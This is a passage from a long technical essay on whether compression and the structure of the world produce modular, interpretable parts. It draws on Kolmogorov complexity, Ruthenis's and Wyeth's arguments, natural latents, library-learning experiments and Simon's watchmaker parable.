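Splits and small steps also differ in how far the function determines them. *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* proves that every yes-or-no function of binary inputs has a unique decomposition into a tree of smaller functions, apart from trivial changes such as reversing a bit twice. Each input enters the tree at only one place. A module of this kind therefore depends on the function, not on how someone programmed it. If a function has no split, its tree is just the function itself.

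Circuits may use the same input or intermediate result many times, and then a function's representation is no longer unique. Poggio and Fraser point out that a function usually has several sparse representations, and they leave open whether training can find one. Danhofer and colleagues also ask which one a network would learn. This matters for interpretability, just as it matters whether code is readable or obfuscated.

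Learning a function is also harder than representing it, as ciphers with secret keys show. Danhofer and colleagues note that learning becomes feasible if the training data include examples for each small part. Some functions can be learned one part at a time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions staircase functions, such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, in which each term builds on a simpler one. A network can learn the simple term first and use it to find the next.

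In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) tested how well neural networks learn to exploit the hidden parts of a function. They built target functions of eight inputs, mostly from parts that take two variables, and trained the networks only on examples of inputs and outputs. Dense networks, in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, learned from examples much less efficiently than networks whose connections the researchers had copied from the target.

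The researchers also tried a method that gives each neuron a position in space, connects only nearby neurons and adjusts the positions during training. They measured the area under the learning curve, which combines the errors at different amounts of data. The method reduced the average area by 27 per cent compared with dense networks over 32 randomly drawn targets, and by 56 per cent for targets made of independent modules. The target's intermediate results were also easier to read from the network's neurons. But dense networks did better when the target was a single function of many variables. Zhou and colleagues don't require a network to recover the target's own graph, since different graphs can compute the same function.

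In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a modular solution was known to exist. They used small networks from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures, such as a skull or a butterfly, by repeatedly choosing among mutated versions. Each network turns the coordinates of a pixel into its colour, and many of its neurons compute recognisable features of the picture. The researchers kept a network's wiring, drew new starting weights and trained it to produce the same image. At best, the trained networks had some recognisable features, and none reached the original solution.

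Do and colleagues recovered more of the structure by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others and then continuing the training. In one example, this left 343 of 5,477 weights. Their test changes one weight at a time and uses an image-recognition model to check whether the picture still shows the same object. Networks cut to the same size by standard methods of removing weights scored zero on it. The test is crude, and networks that each draw a single picture are very different from language models. Still, a modular solution was available in these networks, and ordinary training did not reach it.

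## Whether compression creates modules or hides them

Do and colleagues recovered more of the structure in their small networks by removing neurons that duplicated others. Removing duplicates is a form of compression, so this result suggests that compression makes modules easier to see. One can also argue the opposite, that a perfectly compressed object has no visible structure left.

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis argues that compression creates modules. The shortest lossless description of the world would state each shared regularity only once, as in the programming rule "don't repeat yourself". Whatever several things have in common would move up into a higher-level variable, and whatever several of those variables have in common would move higher still, forming a hierarchy of abstractions. Ruthenis gives the example of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models.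 A program that compressed the Pile into the least possible disk space would have to discover and exploit the abstract regularities in the text.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth takes the view that compression hides modules. A maximally compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a mind that acquires deep knowledge fills up with what looks like noise from outside, although the right machine could execute it. Wyeth thinks a short, readable algorithm for intelligence may be possible, but expects it to learn and rewrite itself until it looks like noise too. Wyeth labels the post intuitive speculation. One commenter replied that such systems could keep a transparent structure, even if their behaviour stayed hard to predict.

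### Why a shortest program looks like noise

Wyeth's premise has a short proof. Let p be a shortest program that prints x, and suppose that a shorter program q prints p. Then one can also print x by running q and running whatever it outputs. This takes the length of q plus a fixed number of bits, c, for the instruction to run the output. If q were more than c bits shorter than p, the combination would be a shorter program for x than p, which is a contradiction. Hence

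K(p) ≥ |p| − c.

A shortest program is therefore incompressible. Suppose 60 per cent of the bits in a billion-bit program were ones. A code that exploits this imbalance uses only 0.971 bits for each bit of the program, by the formula for H(r) given earlier, and so would shorten the program by about 29 million bits. The program could not have been the shortest. The same reasoning rules out any other pattern that a short program could exploit.

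Wyeth also mentions Blum's speedup theorem, which suggests that speed can have a similar effect. According to the theorem, some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. A commenter explains that the faster programs replace long calculations with stored answers that no general method can compute. Like the stored count in Legg's predictor, these answers have no pattern that a reader could use. But the theorem concerns problems constructed for the proof, so it is weak evidence of how many such answers a practical learner would store.

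### Parts inside an incompressible program

The proof describes how the bits look, not what the program does with them. To the grammar in which A stands for 01 and B for AA, we can add a symbol C for 0A1, so that B expands to 0101 and C to 0011. If we flip a coin a million times and write B for heads and C for tails, a program can print the resulting four million bits from the three definitions and a record of the flips. No program can be much shorter, because anyone who has the string can recover all the flips from it.

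With parts this small, writing out 0101 and 0011 takes fewer bits than defining A. But suppose A stands for a thousand random bits instead of 01. The program then needs a thousand bits for A, a million for the order of the blocks and a few hundred for everything else. Writing out A each time it occurs in the definitions of B and C would waste 2,000 bits, so a shortest program does not include the extra copies.

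The program's file looks like noise to a reader who doesn't know how the program uses it, and the bits of A look just like the million that follow. Yet the program has parts that build on one another. Someone who knows where A starts can change one of its bits and predict what will happen to every B and C. So Wyeth's premise is true, but it doesn't follow that a compressed program has no modules.

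The example doesn't show that shortest programs always have readable modules, either. Abram Demski (2025) warns in *Condensation*, a post about Sam Eisenstat's mathematical theory of concepts, that the shortest program for some data could be an "incomprehensible mess", because the mathematics is only about length. Demski remarks that many people instead imagine this program as a beautiful scientific theory.

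### What the shortest code leaves out

A common programming exercise is to print the numbers from 1 to 100, but with "Fizz" in place of multiples of 3, "Buzz" in place of multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" in place of multiples of both. This line of Python does it in 60 characters:

`for i in range(100):print(i%3//2*'Fizz'+i%5//4*'Buzz'or i+1)`

The expression `i%3//2` equals 1 if i + 1 is a multiple of 3 and 0 otherwise, and multiplying a word by 0 deletes it. Replacing ` i+1` with `-~i`, an obscure way to write the same thing, saves one more character. Short code like this can be hard to read and still modular. The rules for 3 and 5 are separate, and someone who has worked out the trick can add a rule for 7 by inserting `+i%7//6*'Bazz'`.

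Much of the difficulty comes from missing names. A name like `founding_year` takes 13 characters, or 104 bits, every time it appears, while a ten-bit number can identify any one of a thousand variables. Readers can learn from the name what the variable refers to, but the computer produces the same output without it, so the shortest code leaves it out.

Readers also rely on repetition. Demski points out that natural languages repeat a lot of information, as when a verb agrees with its subject. Someone who mishears one word can often work it out from the others. The shortest code repeats nothing, so a reader who misunderstands one part finds no hint of the mistake elsewhere.

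Programmers add checks for the same reason, such as tests that state what a function should return for certain inputs. Anyone who has the function can calculate those answers, so the tests contain no new information and a shortest program leaves them out. But a reader can use the tests to check their understanding of the function.

Perfect compression can also mix together facts that a reader wants separately. In a later post, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski gives the example of a weather diary. If half the days are sunny and the rest are equally likely to be cloudy or rainy, the best code is 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, so each day has its own symbols. If all three are equally likely, this code averages 1.67 bits a day, but a day's weather contains only log2 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. A better code packs five days into eight bits, since five days have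 243 possible combinations and eight bits have 256. This shortens a year's record from about 608 bits to 584. But no bit now belongs to a particular day, so a reader has to do arithmetic on a whole block to look up one day. The first code avoids this arithmetic but takes about 4 per cent more space.

Eisenstat's theory of condensation therefore measures how much someone has to read to answer a set of questions, rather than the total length. In the cookbook described earlier, a cook who wants two dishes with the same sauce reads 4,000 bits if each recipe includes the sauce, and 3,500 if the sauce has its own page. If the whole book is one compressed block, the cook may have to unpack all 15.6 million bits.

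Counting only the information readers retrieve, and not what is stored, doesn't always favour shared parts either. If a request for several answers is treated as one question, the best solution is to compress each answer separately and ignore what they have in common. Demski suggests that abstractions become worthwhile when both storage and retrieval are counted.

### When abstractions save nothing

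Ruthenis's argument assumes that abstractions shorten the description of the world. A commenter on *Synthesizing standalone world models part 4* (2025), a later post in Ruthenis's series, objects that this fails if the lowest-level laws of physics are very simple. The laws and the initial state would then be enough to generate the whole history, so describing cells or economies would only add length.

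The short program for the table of perfect chess moves, for example, contains none of the concepts that players use, such as a fork or a passed pawn. Those concepts help people who can't search the whole game tree.

Ruthenis first suggested that abstractions could help compress the initial state, but then conceded that one simple state would be enough, even if everything after it were chaos. In the next reply, Ruthenis argued that a computer needs more digits of the initial state to simulate a longer history within a fixed error. Describing the large structures that eventually arise might convey those digits more briefly than listing them. Ruthenis calls this reasoning "pretty raw", and it assumes that describing the structures takes less information than they provide about the initial state.

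Limited computing time is a better reason to expect abstractions. Nobody can calculate the history of the universe from its laws. The networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on rule 54 also seem to have used moving patterns only when they lacked the computing power to calculate every step. Ruthenis's argument is therefore much more plausible for the shortest description that runs in a reasonable time than for the shortest description of all.

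### A place for every bit

Ruthenis also claims that each bit can go into exactly one variable. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a procedure that creates a new variable for every group of variables, containing what all of them have in common. The procedure then removes from it anything that a larger group including them also shares, and deletes any variable that ends up empty. For the stock of a toy shop, this might put what all products share at the top, what all toys share below it, then what all toy cars share, and the details of each item at the bottom. Ruthenis acknowledges that the procedure assumes shared information can be extracted as a separate variable. That assumption holds for the sauces in the cookbook, but not in general.

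The standard counterexample is a random point and a random line through it. Take a number system with 2^100 elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, which mathematicians call a finite field. A point in the plane has two coordinates, u and v, so it takes 200 bits. A line v = su + t has a slope s and an intercept t, so it also takes 200 bits (vertical lines are too rare to matter). But someone who already has the point needs only the slope to specify the line, because t = v − su. The point and the line together take 300 bits, so their mutual information is

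200 + 200 − 300 = 100 bits.

Unlike a sauce recipe, this information can't be isolated as a separate string. Andrej Muchnik proved that there is no string z of 100 bits that one short program could compute from the point alone and another could compute from the line alone. Shen (2011) outlines the counting argument in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*.

We can treat z as a label on every point and every line. There are about 2^200 points, 2^200 lines and 2^100 labels, so each label belongs to about 2^100 points and 2^100 lines. There are about 2^300 pairs of a point and a line through it. For the labels to match in most pairs, each label would have to account for about 2^200 of them, so nearly all the points with a given label would have to lie on nearly all the lines with that label. But two different points have only one line in common, so M points and M lines can form at most about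 M√M such pairs, which is 2^150 for each label. The labels can therefore match in only about one pair in 2^50.

Extracting a smaller part of the shared information doesn't work either. Shen gives the bound

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|point) + 2K(z|line),

up to a small correction. If z takes almost no extra bits given the point, and almost none given the line, then z contains almost no information. Péter Gács and János Körner had already found this gap between shared and extractable information in Shannon's theory, as Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, recounts.

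A computer can still store the point and the line without repetition by keeping u, v and s, but no variable then holds just what the point and line share. A reader can see the point directly but needs all three numbers to find the line. Storing s, t and u also takes 300 bits, but makes the line easy to read instead of the point. The two codes are equally short but have different parts, so compression doesn't determine the modules in this case.

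A compromise between the shortest code and two separate descriptions is sometimes possible. Romashchenko (2025), in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings*, describes one that works for the field above because it contains a smaller field of 2^50 elements. The point and the line share a common part of 150 bits, and each needs another 100 bits. The total is 350 bits, halfway between the two extremes. Romashchenko proves that no common part gives these values if the field has a prime number of elements.

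Points and lines in finite fields are rare in practice, but noisy copies of the same original, such as two scans of a page, are common. Suppose two copies of a million random bits have independent errors and differ from each other in 11 per cent of positions. By the formula for H(r), they share half a million bits of information. Yet the theorem of Gács and Körner implies that almost none of this can be extracted as a common part. As *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) explains, two sources have an extractable common part only if each contains exactly the same component.

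The shortest description of the two copies, for instance one copy and a list of differences, takes about 1.5 million bits. A scholar would prefer to write down the original and the errors in each copy, but that takes about 1.64 million bits. With three or more copies, the scholar's description is shorter. For a hundred copies, it takes about 33 million bits, while one copy and 99 lists of differences take about 50 million. So compression does favour the hidden common cause, as Ruthenis expects, once there is enough data to determine it.

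The theory of condensation has a similar condition. According to *A summary of condensation* (2026), perfect organisation requires that any single item be enough to determine every shared variable that applies to it. In one of the post's examples, the items are points that form clusters. A single point gives a fairly accurate estimate of its cluster's centre, so the natural description, with a variable for each centre, scores well but not perfectly.

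Ruthenis's procedure also has trouble with information that exists only in a combination of variables. One example is the three coin-flip records described earlier, cut down here to one bit each. Two of the bits are random and the third records whether they differ, so the three contain two bits of information in all. Ruthenis handles such cases by adding a variable for the combined information. Adding one to the two random bits produces a three-bit description of two bits, which Ruthenis admits is a serious inconvenience.

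The procedure resembles partial information decomposition, which tries to divide the information in several sources into unique, shared and combined amounts, and which has the same difficulty. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) restates a proof that, for the three bits above, the standard rules yield three pieces of one bit each, although the total is two bits. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that two systems can have identical pieces but different totals, so no formula can always recover the total from the pieces.

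Ruthenis's general answer to such theorems is that they cover arbitrary objects, while the world has special structure that makes the problem solvable. That may be true, but then the argument depends on what the world is like, not just on compression.

### Translation into a readable language

Ruthenis wants the compressed model in a language that people read, such as Python. Translating a program into Python adds at most a constant to its length, but the result isn't necessarily readable, as with the neural network written in Python. The translation can be a short interpreter followed by the original opaque program, copied out as data.

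In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis replies that if Python is a clumsy language for describing the world, the shortest program will first define a better one and then write the model in it. The definition counts towards the program's total length, so compression favours the simplest definition. Defining the new terms with a neural network would add every parameter to that length. Ruthenis therefore expects a chain of simple definitions. A reader could trace any unfamiliar term back to plain Python and then work forwards, learning new terms along the way. In support, Ruthenis imagines people working out the right language by themselves over several decades. Each link in their chain of concepts would have been simple enough for someone to discover.

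But a simple definition of a language doesn't make everything written in it readable. Rule 110, another of the eight-bit cellular automata, can run any program if the starting row encodes it. Defining the rule takes only eight bits and a short loop, yet a program encoded this way is almost impossible to follow. The shortest description of the world probably wouldn't use rule 110, though.

The shortest chain may also leave out steps that people need. As with the earlier program fragments, turning a block into a function makes the code longer if the program uses that block only once. Mathematicians often state a lemma they need only once, because it gives the reader one result to check before going on. The shortest encoding of the proof would merge the lemma into the main argument. So even if there is a chain of concepts that people could discover, the shortest program may not follow it.

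Ruthenis's reply also assumes that one starting language suits every subject. Python makes many things easier to read than a list of weights does, but something with a short description may not have a readable one in Python. Some programs are hard to understand for reasons other than their length, as the line for "Fizz" and "Buzz" shows on a small scale. Ruthenis makes the conclusion conditional on the universe having an "abstraction-friendly" structure, and still expects some mess from code golf, the game of writing the shortest possible program, but thinks practical adjustments could reduce it.

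### Libraries learned by compression

Some systems use compression to find reusable parts in code. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solved small programming problems, looked for pieces that the solutions had in common and added them to a library. The library made further problems easier to solve.

*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ordinary Python programs. Its system, Librarian, takes three related programs at a time and uses a language model to generate eight ways to rewrite them with a shared library. It rejects any version that passes fewer tests than the original programs and keeps the remaining version with the shortest description.

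The researchers did not simply count characters. They note that players of Perl golf, who compete to write the shortest program in the language Perl, produce famously incomprehensible code. Instead, they measured description length with a language model, using the formula

length = −log2 P(library) − sum of log2 P(program | library),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the text. The model was Qwen 2.5, with seven billion parameters. Because such a model has learned from human code, a conventional name should cost few bits even if it is long, while an obscure trick like `-~i` should cost more than its three characters suggest. The measure can therefore keep some of the names and repetition that a strict count would remove.

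On ten collections, each with 30 solutions to competition problems, Librarian cut the description length by 47 per cent and the number of tokens by 34 per cent. The share of tests passed rose by 6 percentage points to 91 per cent. The libraries contained about ten functions each, and programs called each function about five times on average. But 38 per cent of the functions were used only once in their collection, and strictly minimising length would usually mean merging these back into the programs that call them.

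Kovačič and colleagues also tried choosing the versions with the fewest tokens or the fewest possible paths through the code. Choosing the shortest description reduced both counts too, but choosing by either count did less well on the other measures.

The researchers showed four judges two rewritten versions of the code for each of 19 problems. Description length matched the judges' preferences best, though the number of tokens was also a reasonable guide. The judges had helped write the paper, but they didn't know the scores. Their instructions were to value reusable functions most and not to prefer a version just because its main programs were short, with readability as only one of several other criteria. The study therefore gives weak evidence that compression of this kind produces code that programmers prefer. It didn't test whether readers understood the code faster or made fewer mistakes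 when they changed it.

The evidence that the parts are reusable is somewhat better. The researchers added their selection method to an earlier system, REGAL, and tested the resulting libraries on new problems. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the success rate rose from 49 to 70 per cent on simple drawing tasks and from 90 to 95 per cent on tasks about dates.

The approach has not had a proper test on large codebases. Kovačič and colleagues gave whole software projects to coding agents from the first half of 2025. The agents made the code longer, and the reported results had 1.2 to 9.1 times the description length of the originals. Sometimes an agent wrote and imported a library, then rewrote its functions instead of calling them. Because the agents did so poorly, the researchers didn't run their full method of generating many versions and choosing the shortest. The failure therefore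 reflects what those agents could do and is only weak evidence about compression as a goal.

All the programs in these experiments were Python code that people or language models had divided into named variables and functions before compression. Finding readable parts in raw data or a network's weights is much harder, because nobody has supplied names or a first division into parts.

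## Whether the world is built from nearly separate parts

Ruthenis's argument that compression creates modules works only if things in the world tend to be built from nearly separate parts. Whether they do depends on how complex things form.

### The two watchmakers

Simon gave the best-known argument in a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and both have to stop whenever a customer telephones. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart completely. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. An interruption therefore destroys only the unit he is assembling.

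Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part. To finish a unit of n parts, he must add n in a row without interruption. Counting the ones he loses, the average number of parts he has to place is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

For p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this gives about 2.32 million placements for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 placements to build a unit of ten, and each watch requires 111 such units, so he needs about 1,174 placements per watch. Hora is therefore about 1,970 times as fast. At five seconds per part, he finishes a watch in about an hour and 40 minutes, while Tempus needs 134 days of nonstop work.

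Simon's own estimate was about 4,000. He assumed that each of Hora's attempts at a unit takes only as long as adding five parts. That is about right for interrupted attempts, but nine in ten attempts succeed, and those take as long as adding all ten.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on p. If interruptions are ten times rarer, Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast. Without any interruptions, Tempus would be slightly faster, because he places 1,000 parts and Hora places 1,110.

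The argument also applies to nature, where no watchmaker assembles the parts. They can come together by chance, as long as some combinations last long enough to meet others. Simon concludes that most complex things are hierarchies because other complex forms would have taken too long to appear. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, gives a biological example. Proteins contain functional modules called domains, and evolution makes new proteins partly by shuffling these domains.

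A stable unit can still interact strongly with its surroundings, but Simon offers a physical reason why many don't. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds. In a water molecule, all of these bonds are between the molecule's own atoms, so it attracts its neighbours only through bonds about a tenth as strong. Societies are similar because a person can hold only one conversation at a time and have only a few close friends. In both cases, the limited strong links form within small groups, leaving only weaker ones to connect the groups.

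The story ends when the watch is finished, but natural units can become dependent on each other after they join. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell nucleus or disappeared, and a mitochondrion can no longer live on its own. The argument also doesn't cover things that form without smaller units joining. The swirls in a fast river, for example, mostly come from larger swirls breaking up.

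### Shapes that need few instructions

Hora's method is quick, but it also needs instructions. Ahnert, Johnston and colleagues (2009), in *Self-assembly, modularity and physical complexity*, measured how much information it takes to specify a structure that assembles itself. They imagined building blocks, such as square tiles, with a colour on each side and rules for which colours stick together. There are unlimited blocks of each type, and they attach at random wherever the rules allow. The block types and rules form an assembly kit, and a shape's complexity is the fewest bits needed to describe a kit that always builds it.

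This measure resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with the kit as the program and the physics of how its parts stick together as the computer. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable, because the assembly of a finite shape always ends.

A cross of five squares needs only two types of block. The centre has the first colour on all four sides, and each arm has a second colour, which sticks to the first, on one side. Ahnert and colleagues define the modularity of a structure as

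m = z / b,

where z is the number of blocks in it and b is the number of types in its smallest kit. For the cross, m is 5/2, or 2.5. This definition measures how often a structure reuses its parts, not how weakly they interact. In the terms introduced earlier, it shows that something is composed, but not that it is separable.

The researchers applied the measure to protein complexes, in which several proteins bind together. A complex of 14 proteins that helps other proteins fold takes 31.5 bits, because its symmetry allows the same bonds to recur. An allergen from timothy grass also has 14 proteins but takes 50.2 bits. Among 15,733 known complexes, those with low complexity for their size were far more common.

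Natural selection might favour simple complexes because they work better, but there is another explanation. If a monkey presses keys at random on a typewriter with M keys, the chance that it types the 1,000 digits 0101... is 1/M^1000. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times is enough, and the chance of typing it is 1/M^21. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that random mutations work in a similar way. A shape with a small kit constrains only a small part of the genome, so many more genomes produce it. In many such systems, the probability P of a shape with complexity K' satisfies

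P ≤ 2^(−aK' − b),

where K' is a computable estimate of the shape's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants for the system.

They tested this with simulated populations of genomes that encoded tiles. Every shape of exactly 16 tiles was equally fit, so selection did not favour any one of them. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. Yet these 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the populations. A database of natural RNA showed a similar bias. Strands 30 letters long can fold in about three million ways, but the database contained only 17,603 of these folds, which tended to have short descriptions.

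Other work suggests the bias is widespread. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) lists it as a general property of maps from genes to traits. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports it in biomorphs, the computer-drawn creatures Richard Dawkins used to illustrate evolution, but warns that clear evidence from the development of real organisms will be harder to get. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) adds an external cause, since simple physical constraints often have simple optimal solutions.

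In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) extended the tile model to cubes and tried a billion random sets of rules. The probability of a shape again fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. Their results also show that symmetry matters only if the assembly rules can exploit it. A straight rod of four cubes and a two-by-two square are equally symmetrical, but the rod needs three types of cube while the square needs only one, because four identical corner pieces close into a ring. A rod of 100 cubes needs 51 types, and an L-shape of the same size needs 99.

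All this is better evidence for reuse than for weak interactions. It also allows for much complexity. Each simple shape is more likely than each complex one, but there are vastly more complex shapes. In the simulations, about 70 per cent of the outcomes fell outside the 17 most symmetrical shapes. Johnston and colleagues add that the bias may be weak for complex traits affected by many places in the genome. They link simplicity to separability only tentatively. Simple components tolerate mutations better, so one can perhaps gain a new function without losing its old one, which would help components evolve independently.

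### From small memories to the structure of the world

Another argument starts from human understanding. People can keep only a handful of items in working memory, yet they can make useful predictions about economies and large computer programs. They do this by chunking, or treating a group of details as a single item. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis points out that chunks also help people predict details. Someone who wants to know how a political crisis will affect a friend's job can first estimate its effect on the economy, then on the friend's company, and then on the job. At each step, they can ignore the other companies and jobs.

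Ruthenis takes this as a fact about the world, not only about people. If the world had no such structure, chunking would not make it predictable with a small memory. This argument seems right, though limited. No method of chunking would help with the random table of symptoms described earlier, because the chunks would have nothing to summarise.

But the conclusion holds only for questions that people answer well, and only up to the accuracy they reach. For example, economists often fail to predict recessions.

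### Natural latents

To state the idea exactly, Ruthenis relies on the work of John Wentworth and David Lorell. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ natural over the observed parts X1, ..., Xn if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the parts are independent, so P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ).
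- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for every i.

Here H(Λ | Xi) is the average number of bits that someone who knows Xi still needs to specify Λ. The tolerance ε is zero in the exact case and small otherwise. Mediation can also hold approximately.

Temperature is a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Suppose the parts are well-separated regions, each with a great many molecules. The molecules in any one region are enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so redundancy holds. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing more about those in another, so mediation holds too.

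Two fair coin flips and a third bit that records whether they differ have no natural latent. Redundancy would require Λ to be a function of the first flip alone and of the second flip alone. The flips are independent, so Λ would have to be constant. But knowing a constant doesn't make the three bits independent, because any two still determine the third.

Whether a natural latent exists can depend on how someone groups the parts. Take the noisy copies of a million random bits described earlier, any two of which differ in 11 per cent of positions. Someone with one copy still needs about 320,000 bits to specify the original, so the original isn't a natural latent between two copies. No other variable is either, because almost none of the information the two copies share can be extracted from each one separately. But if a hundred copies are split into two batches of fifty, a majority vote within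 either batch recovers the original almost perfectly, so the original is a natural latent between the batches. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* groups dogs in the same way. Their general statistical properties are approximately a natural latent between large random sets of dogs, though a single dog reveals little about those properties.

Natural latents matter because different models must have them in common. Suppose Alice and Bob divide some observations into the same two parts, make the same predictions about them, and each have latent variables that explain all the dependence between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. This is because Alice's latent can be found from either part alone, so it is information the parts share, and Bob's latent accounts for everything they share.

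Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the first part as his latent, since someone who knows the first part learns nothing more about it from the second. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of the first part alone and, by the same reasoning, of the second part alone.

The theorem still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. For example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about whether heads were in the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

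So if a machine's model explains all the dependence between distant regions of a gas, its variables determine the temperature, however strange they look. The temperature could still be hard to read from them, because the machine could store it in encrypted form.

The theorem also assumes that both sides already agree on the division into parts. Nearly identical probabilities do not always lead to nearly identical natural latents, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows with a counterexample. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests building the latent by resampling each part given the others.

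### Systems that escape notice

The theorem applies only if the world divides in a certain way. People have to find out whether it does, and they may mainly notice the things that divide. Simon conceded that if important systems are complex without being hierarchical, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because we couldn't remember or calculate all their interactions. He did not try to settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because they miss the rest. But he thought his argument about evolution supported the view that the first explanation is at least half the truth.

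The evidence from proteins could have this bias because the public databases contain only complexes whose structures researchers have managed to determine. For decades, the main method worked only on proteins that form regular crystals, so symmetrical complexes may be common in the databases partly because they are easier to study.

One reply is that some of the arguments don't depend on what people notice. Hora's advantage follows from the arithmetic, and simple shapes appeared more often than complex ones in the simulations even though nobody chose the simple ones for being easy to understand.

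But Agrawal and colleagues' simulations were also selective, excluding 98.3 per cent of the random rule sets because these produced structures that grew without limit or differed from one run to the next. This is reasonable for proteins, since a protein that clumps without limit or forms unpredictable shapes usually harms the organism. It would be less reasonable for the world in general, which contains many things that never turn out the same way twice.

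People also notice many systems that they can't analyze into separate parts. For example, they name turbulence and measure it in detail, even though they can't predict each swirl. So people notice more than they understand, but we can't infer from these cases how much of the world goes unnoticed.

### Boundaries that do not line up

Even a closely studied system may not have one natural set of parts. In 1972 the philosopher William Wimsatt distinguished two ways this can happen, one of which he called descriptive complexity. A fruit fly is descriptively complex because the boundaries between its organs, cell types and regions of development cut across one another. In a piece of granite, by contrast, boundaries drawn by chemical composition, density or heat conductivity largely coincide.

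Descriptive complexity alone does little to make a system harder to study. A city has different boundaries for postal districts, schools and drains, but a plumber needs only the map of the drains. A system becomes harder to study when parts in one description strongly influence parts in another, which Wimsatt calls interactional complexity. If this affects every available description, nobody can study the parts in any one of them without bringing in the others.

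A biologist who finds influences crossing every known boundary still has reason to look for a better description, since those influences may not cross a new boundary. Sometimes it is enough to allow a few exceptions, as Simon did for consumers in an economy. But the counting argument for functions of 20 inputs shows that a better division need not exist.

Simon had already answered a related objection from the physicist Walter Elsasser. Elsasser argued that the detailed structure of protein molecules would gradually influence a living cell at every level, whereas such detail averages out in a crystal. Simon replied that one could separate the details that control slow development from those that control the cell's faster chemistry.

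Sickle-cell disease gives each of them some support. A change to a single letter in one gene can damage organs throughout the body, so the detail does not average out. But doctors can trace how the change causes damage. The altered haemoglobin molecules stick together and bend red blood cells out of shape, and the misshapen cells block small blood vessels. A module can be very sensitive to one fact about another module and still be understandable, if there are few such facts.

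### Exceptions to the rules

Byrnes's black tires illustrate that useful rules have long tails of exceptions, many of which history produces. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* calls evolution the foremost domain of "frozen accidents", outcomes that could have been different but have since become fixed. A model made only of neat, general parts would miss these accidents. Natural latents have the same limitation, because the general properties of dogs don't include a particular dog's fear of umbrellas.

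Exceptions don't have to make a model less modular. A learner can memorise the irregular past tense "went" without changing how they handle other verbs. The effect on modularity depends on whether exceptions interact. If each of 20 unusual conditions changes a result in its own way, regardless of the others, a list of 20 entries covers them all, but if every combination has its own result, the list needs about a million.

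Medicines fall somewhere in between. A thousand drugs form 499,500 possible pairs, but a pharmacist needs to look up only the pairs that interact dangerously. This fits Simon's empty world hypothesis, that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. A description can then be short because it can leave out absent connections. But the same drugs form about 166 million groups of three, and researchers have tested very few of those together. If a reference book has few entries for such groups, the drugs in them may rarely interact in new ways, or researchers may just not have tested them.

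### Coarse and fine prediction

Most successful attempts to divide systems into nearly separate parts are coarse. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, so the same system can count as nearly decomposable at one level of accuracy but not at another.

Suppose a quantity gets 90 per cent of its variation from its own module and the rest from 1,000 independent outside quantities, which contribute 0.01 per cent each. Explaining 99 per cent of the variation then requires tracking 900 of the outside quantities as well as the module. This is a serious problem for the claim that powerful predictors can be modular, because much of their power may lie in the last few per cent.

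The problem disappears if the outside quantities matter only through a total or an average, as in Simon's building, because one extra number then captures their effect. Other fine details can't be summarized this way. The next word in a novel may depend on a name that appeared 200 pages earlier, which no average over the book would preserve. Yet a reader who knows where to look needs only that name. Fine-grained prediction becomes unmanageable when it depends on many separate details at once and no short summary can replace them.

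### A test that does not depend on understanding

Everything in textbooks would be modular whether the whole world is modular or only the part people have understood. To find out which is true, researchers would have to choose what to predict without regard to whether anyone understands it. For example, they could pick measurements at random from large archives of weather, medical and ecological data.

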